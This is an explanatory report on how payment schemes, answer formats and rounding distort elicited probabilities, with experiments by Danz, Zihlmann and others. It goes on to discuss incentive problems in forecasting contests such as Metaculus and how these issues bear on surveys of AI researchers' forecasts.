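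Reports were pulled more strongly toward 50% when the known chance was farther from it. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved 29% of the way to 50% when the chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. By that estimate, the average report is about 29% for a 20% chance and about 33% for a 30% chance, so more than half of the difference between them is lost.

Errors of this kind can change the conclusion of a study. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund found that men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with the binarized rule. When participants did not see the odds, women put their chance of finishing first 15 points lower than men who had performed equally well did. When participants saw the odds, the gap was 4 points and no longer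 significant, and differences in confidence no longer helped explain why more men competed. A survey comparing AI experts with the public could miss a real disagreement in the same way, if one group's beliefs lie much closer to 50% than the other's.

### Incentives that work in theory and incentives that work on people

Danz and colleagues therefore distinguish between theoretical and behavioral incentive compatibility. A payment scheme is incentive-compatible in theory if honesty is the best choice for a payee who meets the scheme's assumptions, which can be shown with algebra. They call it behaviorally incentive-compatible if it moves actual people toward honesty, which only an experiment can establish. They propose two tests of behavioral incentive compatibility, both of which they describe as weak. Telling people more about the incentives should make them more truthful, and most people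 who choose directly among the payments should pick the one that is best in theory.

The binarized rule failed the first of these tests, the urn experiment. In the second, 162 participants chose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red and a blue ticket, and were told that the red ticket would count with a chance of 20% or 30%. The pairs carried the same odds as the answers on the binarized rule's scale. Most people did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket's chance was 20%, 51% chose a pair whose two tickets were more alike than in the best pair, and 20% chose one whose tickets were less alike. When it was 30%, the shares were 38% and 19%. Nobody had to report a belief, so confusion about how to state a probability can't explain these choices. However, unlike the students in the urn experiment, these participants were not told how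 to get the best odds.

The urn experiment is a limited test of payment itself, because every group could win the $8 and none worked for a flat fee. The group without information may have answered well because they trusted the experimenter's sentence, or because copying the number on the screen was the obvious thing to do. A known probability also leaves nothing to work out, so effort can't improve the answer much. The two harder guesses in each round partly answer this objection, because the students had to revise a probability after seeing the balls drawn, and the pattern was similar though weaker. When the right answer was not close to either 50% or certainty, 11.6% of answers were exactly 50% if the odds were displayed, compared with 2.9% if they were not.

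Danz and colleagues are uneasy about the obvious remedy of hiding the odds and assuring people that honesty pays. Incentives are supposed to motivate people to tell the truth, and they aren't doing that if the scheme works only when people don't know the odds. They suggest asking for less precision instead. An experimenter who only needs to know whether someone's belief is above 30% can ask just that question, and make the difference in payment between the two answers large enough to notice.

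### Flat fees online

Two online studies by overlapping teams have compared paying for accuracy with paying a flat fee. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, recruited 470 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to the binarized rule, the BDM mechanism or a flat fee. The flat fee was 20 cents per paid belief, and the two accuracy-based schemes paid 27 and 24 cents on average, so the groups earned similar amounts and differed mainly in whether their answers affected their pay.

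The questions were of three kinds. Some had a known probability, such as the chance that a fair die shows six or less. Others asked how sure people were of a fact, such as whether West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy. The rest asked how well other people knew such facts. Everyone first answered comprehension questions about the scale and the payment.

On the questions with known probabilities, average accuracy did not differ between the three methods. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference reliably but could easily have missed a small one. Less-educated participants were more accurate under both paid methods than under the flat fee, but other participants were not. Numeracy and attention were associated with better answers to the same degree under all three methods.

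People answered exactly 50% to questions about facts and about other people's knowledge most often under the flat fee, less often under the BDM mechanism and least often under the binarized rule. Answers other than 50% were also more likely to lean in the right direction under the binarized rule. Some people who answer 50% are undecided and others have not tried, and incentives seem to reduce the second kind of answer. Healy and Kagel also list noise and default answers such as 50% as the weaknesses of unpaid elicitation.

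This seems to clash with the urn experiment, where the binarized rule produced more answers of 50% when people could see the odds, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Burdea and Woon compared the rule with a flat fee, under which answering 50% takes the least effort. Danz and colleagues compared the rule with and without the odds on display, and 50% is the safe bet when people can see the odds. A payment can discourage people from answering 50% to save effort and still encourage them to answer 50% to be safe.

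The later study, by Banko-Ferran and colleagues (2026), again compares the three methods online, but its results are less favourable to paying for accuracy. Errors were larger under the binarized rule than under the flat fee. They were also larger under the BDM mechanism, though to a lesser extent. Both schemes took more of people's time and effort. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the blog of the research centre behind the paper, adds that people who found the BDM mechanism difficult often tried harder, and their answers improved. Under the binarized rule, neither extra effort nor high numeracy helped.

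The earlier study found that the methods that paid for accuracy did as well as the flat fee, and the later one found that they did worse. Neither found that paying for accuracy improved the average answer where the right probability was known. Burdea and Woon's finding about education comes from a subgroup in a study they call exploratory, so it needs replicating before an organiser relies on it.

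### Effort without honesty, or a gain that complexity cancels

Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed the literature and found that unpaid answers do about as well as those given under rather complex payment schemes. They rank unpaid answers as the easiest method to follow and the quadratic and binarized rules as among the hardest. The BDM mechanism falls in the middle, though its difficulty depends on how the experimenter presents it. The binarized rule adds another layer of chance to a rule that people already find abstract. Charness and colleagues suspect that this complexity is why the popular paid methods do no better than simply asking.

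Charness and colleagues don't recommend giving up on payment. People who earn nothing for accuracy may not bother to think, and they may shade their answers to look good or to justify what they have done. Charness and colleagues conjecture that simple paid methods would do better than both the flat fee and the complex schemes, though very few studies have made that comparison. One such method asks how many of ten similar events will happen and pays a prize if the guess is exactly right. It is easy to see that an honest guess is best, but the guess reveals a belief less precisely. If the ten events are independent and equally likely, two is the best guess for anyone who puts the chance of each event between about 18% and 27%.

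On their reading, payment does help, but the difficulty of understanding the payment scheme cancels the gain. The other reading is that payment makes people put in effort but does little for their honesty, because most people who answer such questions have no reason to lie. Burdea and Woon lean toward this second reading, and suggest that the quality of online answers depends less on whether a scheme rules out dishonest reports than on how hard the task is to understand and how much thought the payment prompts.

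The strongest evidence that payment raises effort comes from questions that take some work. *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) found that paying people for accuracy raised their effort when they forecast inflation. It also reduced the average upward bias in their forecasts by 3.4 percentage points and disagreement among respondents by a third. Extra effort doesn't improve answers about a die in this way, which may be why paid and unpaid answers look alike in so many experiments with dice and urns. Experimenters can check the answers in these tasks exactly, but the tasks are poor tests of how much effort helps.

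Complexity accounts well for the results with the BDM mechanism. Numerate people cope with it better, as do people who reason consistently about chance in Burfurd and Wilkening's experiment, and a short quiz halved the errors of students in Melbourne. Complexity accounts less well for the results with the binarized rule. If the rule were merely hard to understand, numerate people should do better with it, and in the 2026 study they didn't. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test also didn't predict who misreported in the Information group. Students with high scores did benefit more from the calculator, so some of the trouble is arithmetic. The rest looks more like temptation, because people can see a way to improve poor odds while giving up very little, and many take it.

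Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different schemes and different questions. Incentive payments can improve answers that take work, but they add little when the answer is easy to see. A complicated scheme can cancel that benefit, and the binarized rule can make answers worse when people are shown its odds.

### Experts answering long AI surveys

These experiments used students and online workers, who differ from experts. The benefit to less-educated participants is the least likely to apply to an AI panel, which contains few of them. The finding that paid and unpaid answers about dice were equally accurate doesn't apply well either, because a forecast of AI progress in 2030 may need an hour of reading, which an unpaid panellist can skip without anyone noticing.

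The result most likely to carry over to forecasts about AI is the pull toward 50% when people can see the odds. It did not depend on attitudes to risk or on Cognitive Reflection scores, and numeracy did not fix the binarized rule online. It was also stronger at 20% than at 30%, and many of the most important questions about AI concern probabilities far below 20%. An organiser who shows experts a table of winning chances beside a question about catastrophe would be inviting them to report 11% instead of 1%. The result may not apply to AI researchers, because many of them could work out the odds without the table, and could also work out that the honest report wins most often. Nobody knows whether seeing the odds or knowing that honesty wins most often would influence them more.

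If an organiser wants to pay for accuracy on questions that resolve soon, the BDM mechanism seems the better choice for a numerate panel, with a quiz beforehand. The flat fee is reasonable for the rest of the survey. On a long questionnaire, the incentive for precision shrinks to almost nothing anyway. Suppose the organiser offers a $100 prize under the binarized rule and pays for one question out of forty, chosen at random. A ten-point error then costs the expert two and a half cents on average, which is too little to hold her attention through the thirty-fifth question.

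Asking for the effort directly may work better. *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* describes experiments in a representative online survey, where payment for accuracy improved people's estimates of public school spending but not of average earnings by degree. Spikes in the answers suggest that the paid respondents looked up the spending figure. Encouraging people to use a search engine, without paying them for accuracy, produced very similar results. Such searching spoils a study of what people already believe, but forecasters on an AI panel are supposed to do research, and the organiser can pay them for the hours it takes.

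## Reports that drift toward a default answer

Danz and colleagues found that people lean toward 50% when they can see the odds that a payment scheme gives them. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, hid the odds and found that reports still leaned toward the middle. Zihlmann attributes part of this tendency to the question itself. People who are unsure how to put a number on something drift toward the answer that gives every option on the form an equal share, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for a question with four options. This causes compression, where reports vary less than the beliefs behind them, so low probabilities come out too high and high ones too low.

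### Moving the default

The default answer depends on how many options the form lists, so an experimenter can move it without changing the event or the payment. Zihlmann did this in four settings.

In the Fribourg laboratory, 101 people estimated how likely they were to rank first in a random group of four. Half of them divided 100% between "first" and "not first", and the other half divided it among the four ranks. Everyone knew that only the number for first place affected their pay. The average report for first place was 37.7% on the two-option form and 21.6% on the four-option form. One person in four must come first, so the average should be 25%. A researcher would therefore conclude that people are overconfident only if they used the two-option form.

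The same laboratory sessions included an urn task like the Melbourne one, in which people saw a ball and judged how likely it was to have come from urn A rather than urn B. In a second version, Zihlmann split urn B into two identical urns, B and C. The chance of urn A stayed the same, but the default answer fell from 50% to 33%. The binarized rule determined who won a prize of 8 Swiss francs (about $8), and participants heard only that their most accurate guess would earn the most.

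For a field test, Zihlmann worked with a Swiss non-profit that runs a betting pool for every football World Cup. In 2022 its betting slips included an extra game about four matches, and the bettors didn't know they were in a study. On some slips, bettors estimated how likely France was to beat or draw with Denmark. On others, they estimated the chances of a French win, a draw and a Danish win separately, and Zihlmann added up the first two.

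The German central bank ran the fourth experiment in its June 2022 household survey. Respondents divided 100% probability among ranges of possible inflation rates. Two of the ten ranges on one form covered rates between −2% and 2%, compared with six of the fourteen on the other. Respondents earned nothing for accuracy, so the survey provides little evidence about incentives, but central banks take such answers seriously.

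| Setting | People | Default answers compared | Average reports | Weight on the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 104 | 33% and 50% | 46% and 50% | 0.26 |
| Ranking first of four | 101 | 25% and 50% | 22% and 38% | 0.64 |
| Football bets | 415 | 50% and 67% | 54% and 62% | 0.45 |
| Inflation between −2% and 2% | 2,477 | 20% and 43% | 6% and 9% | 0.13 |

The last column is the change in the average report divided by the change in the default. In the ranking task, for example, the default moved by 25 points and the average report by 16, which gives 0.64.

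Listing more options may change people's judgments as well as move the default. A slip with a separate line for a draw reminds bettors that matches can end in draws, and psychologists have long known that people judge an event to be likelier when its parts are spelled out. Of the four tasks, the urn task best isolates the effect of the default, because an extra identical urn gives people nothing new to think of. Its weight of 0.26 is well below the figures for ranking and football, so reminders may account for some of the larger shifts.

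### Cognitive uncertainty

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, propose that people lean on an answer that carries no information because they know their own thinking is unreliable. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about whether her answer is the best she could give, which differs from uncertainty about the event. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is uncertain about the toss but has no doubt about the number. A panellist who writes 20% for a Millennium Prize solution may suspect that another hour of thought would have taken her to 10% or 40%.

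Enke and Graeber measure this doubt by asking people, after they state a probability, how certain they are, in percent, that the correct probability is within one percentage point of their answer. For an answer of 20%, that means between 19% and 21%. Any certainty below 100% counts as cognitive uncertainty. In tasks that asked people to revise a probability in light of evidence, more than 90% of answers showed some.

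More than 3,000 people took part in these online experiments, which also covered the valuation of lotteries and forecasts of economic variables. People's probabilities bunched more toward 50% at each step from the least uncertain quarter to the most uncertain. Their doubts were well founded, since people who expressed more uncertainty gave more variable answers when they saw the same problem again. When Enke and Graeber made some problems harder, by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or adding another stage of chance, both uncertainty and bunching increased. This shows that difficulty causes bunching, though Enke and Graeber leave open whether it does so through the errors themselves or through people's awareness of them.

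Their model treats thinking as a kind of sampling. A person who thinks about a problem gets an impression that is right on average but noisy, as if she had made N draws from an urn whose share of winning balls is the correct answer. She combines this impression with a starting assumption, which she treats as equivalent to M draws. Her report gives the impression a weight of N/(N + M) and the starting assumption the rest. If M is 3, the impression gets a weight of 0.9 when N is 27 and 0.7 when N is 7.

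On this account, it is reasonable for a forecaster with noisy impressions to lean on a starting assumption, because she would score worse if she ignored it. But an even split among the options on a form is a bad starting assumption for most questions about AI. A base rate would be better, where one exists.

### Two experts who agree

The model comes down to one line, where k is the weight on the person's own belief:

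report = k × belief + (1 − k) × default.

In an invented example, two experts both believe that an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening by some date. A survey asks them for the probability in a yes-or-no format, so the default is 50%. The first expert has thought about the matter for years and has a k of 0.9, so she reports 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8%. The second is new to it and has a k of 0.7, so he reports 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.4%. A reader comparing the two reports would think the second expert is more than twice as worried as the first.

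Suppose the organiser asks the second expert again, with three options: a catastrophe, a serious accident that falls short of one, or neither. The default drops from 50% to 33.3%, and he reports 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 33.3 = 11.4%. His belief is still 2%, but his report has fallen by 5 points because the default fell by 16.7. The organiser can divide 5 by 16.7 to get the weight on the default, 0.3, so k is 0.7. Subtracting the default's share, 0.3 × 50 = 15, from his first report of 16.4 leaves 1.4, and dividing that by 0.7 recovers his belief of 2%.

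Zihlmann proposes this correction for groups rather than individuals, because an expert who answers twice may remember the first answer and repeat it. An organiser would give each format to a random half of the panel, estimate the average weight on the default from the difference between the halves, and correct everyone's answer with it. In the example that average is 0.2, so the corrected answers are (6.8 − 10)/0.8 = −4% for the first expert and (16.4 − 10)/0.8 = 8% for the second. Both are wrong, and the negative one is impossible, but their average is exactly 2%. The method can recover a group's average belief but not each member's, so it can't show whether two particular experts disagree.

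Compression can create an apparent disagreement only between people whose beliefs are on the same side of the default. On a yes-or-no question, where the default is 50%, no amount of compression turns a belief of 20% into a report of 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the panel survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a quarter of experts gave 81% for a solution by 2040 and another quarter gave 30%. Those two groups do disagree, and if their reports are compressed toward 50%, their beliefs are further apart than their reports.

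### How far to trust the correction

Zihlmann's method requires only a second version of the form, not a track record, so it is attractive for forecasts about 2040. But the evidence that corrected forecasts are better is mixed.

In the urn task, where the right answer is known, the corrected number was closer to it than the reported number in about 80% of cases. However, average error differed significantly between the two only after Zihlmann left out answers that were probably slips, such as typing 24% for 74%. The correction also removed much of people's well-known tendency to respond too weakly to evidence and base rates. On the scale economists use, where 1 is the correct response, the raw reports scored 0.66 for evidence and 0.60 for base rates. The corrected numbers scored 0.87 and 1.04, neither statistically distinguishable from 1.

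For the ranking task, the corrected average was 15.5%, which would make people underconfident. Zihlmann also asked everyone which rank was most likely for them, and 15.8% chose first place. The two figures are close, which is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the share of people who think first place is their most likely rank need not equal the average probability that people give to first place.

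Whether the correction improved the football forecasts depends on the measure. The corrected numbers did 16.5% better on the plain distance between the forecast and what happened. But that is not a proper score because, like the payment to Neyman's weather forecaster, it rewards claims of certainty, so any adjustment that pushes sensible forecasts towards 0% or 100% will look like an improvement. On squared error, which is a proper score, the average loss of the corrected forecasts was no different from that of the reports. The correction also raises an average report of 75% that France would at least draw with Denmark to about 95%, which is very confident for a single football match. In the inflation survey the corrected numbers beat the reports on every measure, but that test had only one outcome. Inflation in June 2023 was 6.4%, far outside the range from −2% to 2%, so a method that lowered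 the average probability of that range was likely to do well.

For forecasts of AI catastrophe, the weakest assumption is that the weight on the default is the same for every belief. Zihlmann warns that his straight-line model may fail near 0% and 100%, where other studies find that people deviate less. He suggests that the low weight in the inflation survey may reflect how improbable the event was. If a panel's average report on a yes-or-no question is 10%, a weight of 0.13 implies an average belief of 4%, but the urn task's weight of 0.26 implies an impossible −4%. An organiser who wants to correct forecasts of catastrophe therefore has to estimate the weight on those questions, and even then the corrected number would be rough.

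### Scales, years and occupations

The answer scale can also move forecasts. When FRI compared percentages with odds of the form "1 in X" for questions about existential risk, the odds produced much lower estimates. On a percentage scale, small risks are crowded together just above zero (1 in 10,000 is 0.01%), and people who don't want to write 0% often write 1%. With odds, each tenfold reduction takes one more zero, and there is no obvious middle to drift toward. But odds have a tempting default of their own, since "one in a million" is a stock phrase for anything very unlikely. We can't tell from the comparison which scale is closer to people's beliefs, but it does suggest that many respondents had no firm idea of the size of the risk.

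The longest record of such effects comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its latest survey, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got answers from about 10%.

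The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, their date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Earlier editions had the same discrepancy. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported answers from the 2016 edition of 45 years for tasks and 122 years for full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives 2047 and 2116 for the 2023 edition. The gap has narrowed from 77 years to 56 since 2016, but it is still longer than the wait until 2042.

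Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and wording may contribute. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of nurses, priests and judges and how long it would take to replace them, although the question is about feasibility, while "every task" makes them think about what machines can do. A journalist's choice between the two questions affects the headline date more than eight years of progress in AI, which brought the date for tasks forward by 19 years.

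Forecasts can also depend on how a survey asks about time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces the wording of a similar 2019 survey, which asked some respondents how likely human-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10% and other fixed levels. The two versions should produce the same curve of probability over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people given fixed years gave later forecasts than people given fixed probabilities.

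Drift toward 50% can't explain this by itself. Suppose someone believes the probability is 10% after 10 years, 50% after 30 and 80% after 50, and reports with a k of 0.7. Her reports will be 22%, 50% and 71%. She overstates the probability at 10 years and understates it at 50, but she still reaches 50% at 30 years. Another possible cause is the list of years itself, which may suggest to respondents that 10 years is soon and 50 years is a long time. When the question fixes the probabilities instead, people have to come up with the number of years themselves.

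AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 survey asked about outcomes like human extinction in four different ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is good evidence that people weren't reacting to a particular phrase, but weaker evidence that they believe the chance is 5%. If the four versions all asked for a percentage, they probably shared whatever default goes with that scale, which would push all four answers in the same direction. Under the straight-line model, even a person who believed the chance was zero would report 5% if her k were 0.9.

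### Rounding

Most people also round their probabilities. The football bettors had to use whole numbers, so anyone who thought an outcome had a 0.4% chance had to either rule it out by writing 0% or more than double its probability by writing 1%. Even without that rule, people often choose multiples of five or ten.

Rounding interferes with the correction for compression. If the second expert in the example above rounds his two reports to whole numbers, they become 16% and 11%. The estimated weight is still 0.3, but the recovered belief is 1.4% instead of 2%. If he rounds to the nearest five, they become 15% and 10%, and the recovered belief is zero. Rounding errors partly cancel in a large sample if people round up about as often as they round down. There's no reason to expect this for small probabilities, because some people refuse to write 0% while others write it for anything below 2%.

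Rounding also makes medians jump. The median answer to the general question about extinction or a similar loss of human power doubled from 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey to 10% in the latest one, but concern did not necessarily double. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had moved from 10% or more to below 10%, the median would have fallen too, possibly to 5%, because few people who round choose 7% or 8%. When people round their answers, the share of respondents at or above a threshold is a steadier measure of change than the median.

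A round number may also be an honest report of an imprecise belief. A forecaster who writes 10% often means "somewhere around 10%", and one who writes 11% seems to claim more precision, but the survey records both as single points.

### When the honest answer is a range

Zihlmann says that perhaps the most fundamental challenge for his approach is knowing whether people hold probabilistic beliefs at all. His correction is meant to recover the probability a person believes from the one they report. But an expert who has thought hard about AI catastrophe may conclude that the evidence supports anything between 1% and 10%, and that nothing she knows favours one point in that range over another. She has no single probability to recover, and the most accurate report she can give is the range.

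Paying people for honest probability ranges is much harder than paying them for honest single probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, require that the honest range earn, on average, at least as much as any other report, whichever probability in the range is correct. They prove that no fixed scoring rule can meet this requirement and also give people a positive reason to be honest.

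The quadratic payment of 100 minus 100 times the squared error shows why. An expert who is sure of 1% earns 99.01 on average for saying so, one who is sure of 5% earns 95.25, and one who is sure of 10% earns 91. Suppose the organiser adds the option of answering "1% to 10%", with one payment if the event happens and another if it doesn't. To stop an expert with that range from doing better by reporting 1% or 10%, the option must earn on average at least 99.01 if the right probability is 1% and at least 91 if it is 10%. The lowest payments that do this are 10.9 if the event happens and 99.9 if it doesn't. But they earn 95.45 on average when the probability is 5%, so the expert who is sure of 5% now does better to pretend to be unsure. If the organiser lowers the payments to stop her, reporting 1% beats the range when the right probability is 1%, or reporting 10% beats it when the right probability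 is 10%.

The only fixed rules that survive, Singh and colleagues show, pay the same for every report, as a flat fee does.

They solve this by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose an expert's honest range is 1% to 10%, and an official will choose a policy by acting on a single point in the range she reports. If she knows that he always takes the midpoint, she may as well report 5.5%. So the official announces beforehand that he will draw the point at random after she reports, with every position in the range possible. If the draw lands a third of the way up, he acts on 4%. He then pays her a share of what his decision turns out to be worth. Because she doesn't know which point he will use, an error at either end of the range may cost her money, so her best report is the honest range.

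The proof assumes that the expert lets the official's draw settle her own indecision. If the draw lands a third of the way up her range, she too must judge her prospects as if the probability were 4%. That is a strong assumption about someone who gave a range because she couldn't defend any one point in it. The scheme is also more complicated than the binarized rule, and the expert still can't be paid until the outcome is known.

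An organiser running a flat-fee survey can get much of the same information by asking for the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities along with the best guess. Enke and Graeber's certainty question is quicker and would also show which answers are most likely to have drifted toward the default.

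## Metaculus and forecasting contests that reward rank

Outside the laboratory, organisers rarely pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule. They usually run contests and give prizes to the entrants with the best scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that one large prize draws more attention than many small payments and costs less to hand out. Contests often rank entrants by the Brier score, which is proper, but a proper score rewards honesty only in people who want the best expected score, and contestants want to beat each other.

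### A prize for the best score

Suppose ten forecasters all believe there is a 60% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test this year, and the one with the best Brier score wins $1,000. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, she has the best score whenever the system passes, so she wins 60% of the time. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but the prize depends only on rank.

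The other nine can reason the same way. If six people report 100% and four report 0%, each of the six again has a 10% chance of winning (60% ÷ 6), and so does each of the four (40% ÷ 4). Nobody gains by changing. Someone who switched from 100% to 0% would have an 8% chance, and someone who went back to 60% would never win. None of the ten reports is what the forecaster believes. They still average 60%, but their median is 100%.

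Witkowski and colleagues mention a 2013 model in which the plain average of strategic forecasts like these is more accurate than the average of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts, which can make use of honest reports, consistently beat plain averaging in practice.

Real contestants do behave strategically. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, also rewarded rank when it created the title of superforecaster for the top 2% of its forecasters.

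### What more questions do

Suppose the contest has many independent questions, each with a 60% chance of a "yes", and nine forecasters report 60% every time. The table shows the tenth forecaster's chance of winning the prize if she reports a higher number on every question. If she honestly reported 60% as well, her chance would be 10%.

| Her report on every question | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
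|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 60% | 38% | 38% |
| 80% | 60% | 19% | 2% |
| 100% | 60% | 6% | almost 0% |

With enough questions, large exaggerations no longer improve a forecaster's chance of winning, because the expected loss in score adds up with every question while luck evens out. A two-point exaggeration still helps, since it breaks the tie with nine identical rivals, but it does little harm to the organiser's data.

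Real rivals disagree with each other, so ties matter less. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated contests with about 30 varied entrants. They used the rule that Metaculus, a platform that hosts many public forecasts about AI, then applied to questions with numerical answers. One entrant knew the exact distribution each answer would come from. In a five-question contest, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest, 16.2% if she distorted her forecast on one question, and 17.3% if she distorted two. These gains are probably a little too high, because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many distortions they tried. In contests of more than roughly ten questions, distorting one forecast gained her much less. Luck is the larger problem in a five-question contest, since an entrant chosen at random would finish in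 the top three about 10% of the time, compared with 13.5% for her honest forecasts.

Contests about AI gain less from extra questions, because the answers tend to be correlated. Whether AI systems pass a mathematics test, a coding test and a biology test by 2028 depends heavily on how fast AI improves in general. If a single cause settled all hundred questions, the contest would in effect have one question, and the forecaster who exaggerated every forecast in the same direction would again win 60% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster when its questions are copies of each other.

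### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition mechanism (ELF), draws the winner at random with unequal odds. With n forecasters and one event,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

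where the score is 1 minus the squared error. If all ten forecasters in the example report 60%, each has a 10% chance. Someone who reports 100% has an 11.6% chance if the system passes the test and a 3.6% chance if it fails, which averages 8.4%. Honesty is best because her own score counts just as it would in a direct payment, and she can't change the others' scores.

For a contest with many questions, the organiser can choose one at random and run the lottery on that question alone. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even when the answers are correlated, so the method suits questions about AI. The drawback is that the best forecaster will probably lose. In a contest of n forecasters, her chance of winning can't exceed 2/n, however many questions there are. That limit is 20% with ten forecasters and 0.2% with a thousand.

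A second version holds a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the proof that honest reporting is the best strategy assumes that news about one question doesn't change anyone's beliefs about another, which is unrealistic for questions about AI. The contest also needs a very large number of questions. If the best of ten forecasters has a Brier score 0.05 better than everyone else's, she wins each lottery with a probability of 10.5%, against 9.9% for each rival. Her lead over any one rival reaches twice its standard error only after about 26,000 questions.

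Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful contest that has used either ELF or a later design that adds randomness to the choice of winner and gets nearly honest reports. They see the randomness as an important reason for this.

### Scoring people against their peers

Srinivasan and colleagues try to reduce the luck that comes from outcomes while still picking a definite winner. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88 and one who said 50% gets 0.25, so the worse forecaster gets the better (lower) score by luck. Their method, WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), compares each report with an estimate of the event's probability.

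To score a forecaster on one question, a computer excludes her reports. It uses everyone else's reports on the other questions to find the way of combining them that best fits the known outcomes, such as averaging the reports of the few most accurate forecasters. It then combines their reports on this question in the same way. If the result is 4%, a forecaster who reported 6% has a squared error of 0.0004, and one who reported 50% has a squared error of 0.21.

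Srinivasan and colleagues prove that when forecasters are scored against the true probability, honesty can be each one's best strategy if the others are honest. They also prove that scoring against a less noisy reference is more likely to identify the best forecaster. WOMAC is too complex for them to analyse its incentives directly. On real forecasting data, its results predicted forecasters' scores and ranks on new questions better than the standard contest's did.

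The estimate for one question uses only the outcomes of others, so an organiser could in principle score a forecast about 2040 as soon as enough shorter-term questions had resolved. The method can fail if forecasters share an error, as they did when most participants in FRI's 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. If nine people say 10% and a tenth, who has seen evidence that the others missed, says 60%, the estimate will be close to 10%, and she will score badly even if the event happens. If she expects this, she has a reason to move her forecast toward the crowd's. Paying people to predict their peers' forecasts creates the same temptation.

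### How Metaculus scores and pays

When Sempere and Lawsen wrote their critique, Metaculus forecasters generally lost points only if they were both confident and wrong, so they gained by answering as many questions as possible. Sempere and Lawsen thought that a newcomer who copied the community's median forecast on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the ten highest-ranked forecasters had done worse per question than the community forecast.

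Scores that compare forecasters with their rivals' average score also reward copying. If one rival says 20% and another says 60%, someone who copies the average forecast of 40% gets a Brier score 0.04 better than the rivals' average score, whether or not the event happens. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about a question therefore gains by answering it. Copied answers also make the community forecast slower to respond to news, because few people who copy come back to update.

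Rewarding the average score per question discourages people from answering hard questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly.

Metaculus replaced its old points system in 2023. Its contests now use a peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of the other forecasters' scores. Someone who gives 72% to an event that happens, when everyone else gives 60%, gets about 18 points. Forecasters lose many points for confident mistakes and gain very few by copying the crowd.

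The prize money is also spread more evenly than it would be with a single prize for first place. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the human entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, share $5,000 in proportion to their points, and the most points go to those who are closest to the right answer for longest. For someone with a comfortable total, an extra point earns about the same amount whatever happens, so forecasting honestly is close to the best strategy.

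A forecaster whose total score is near zero still has a reason to gamble. Suppose she has no points before the last question, and her rivals all forecast 60%, which is also what she believes. If she forecasts 60%, she gets no points and no money. If she forecasts 90%, she gains 41 points if the event happens and loses 139 if it doesn't. Metaculus doesn't charge forecasters for negative totals, so by her own estimate she has a 60% chance of earning some money.

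Dividing a fixed pot in proportion to scores also distorts the reports a little. Witkowski and colleagues show that this gives people a reason to lean toward less likely outcomes. When something unexpected happens, most people score badly, so the total is lower and each point earns a larger share of the pot.

### Questions that take years to settle

Many questions about AI have the form "Will this happen by 2030?" They can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. Sempere and Lawsen show how this affects scoring on Good Judgment Open and other platforms that average a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stays open.

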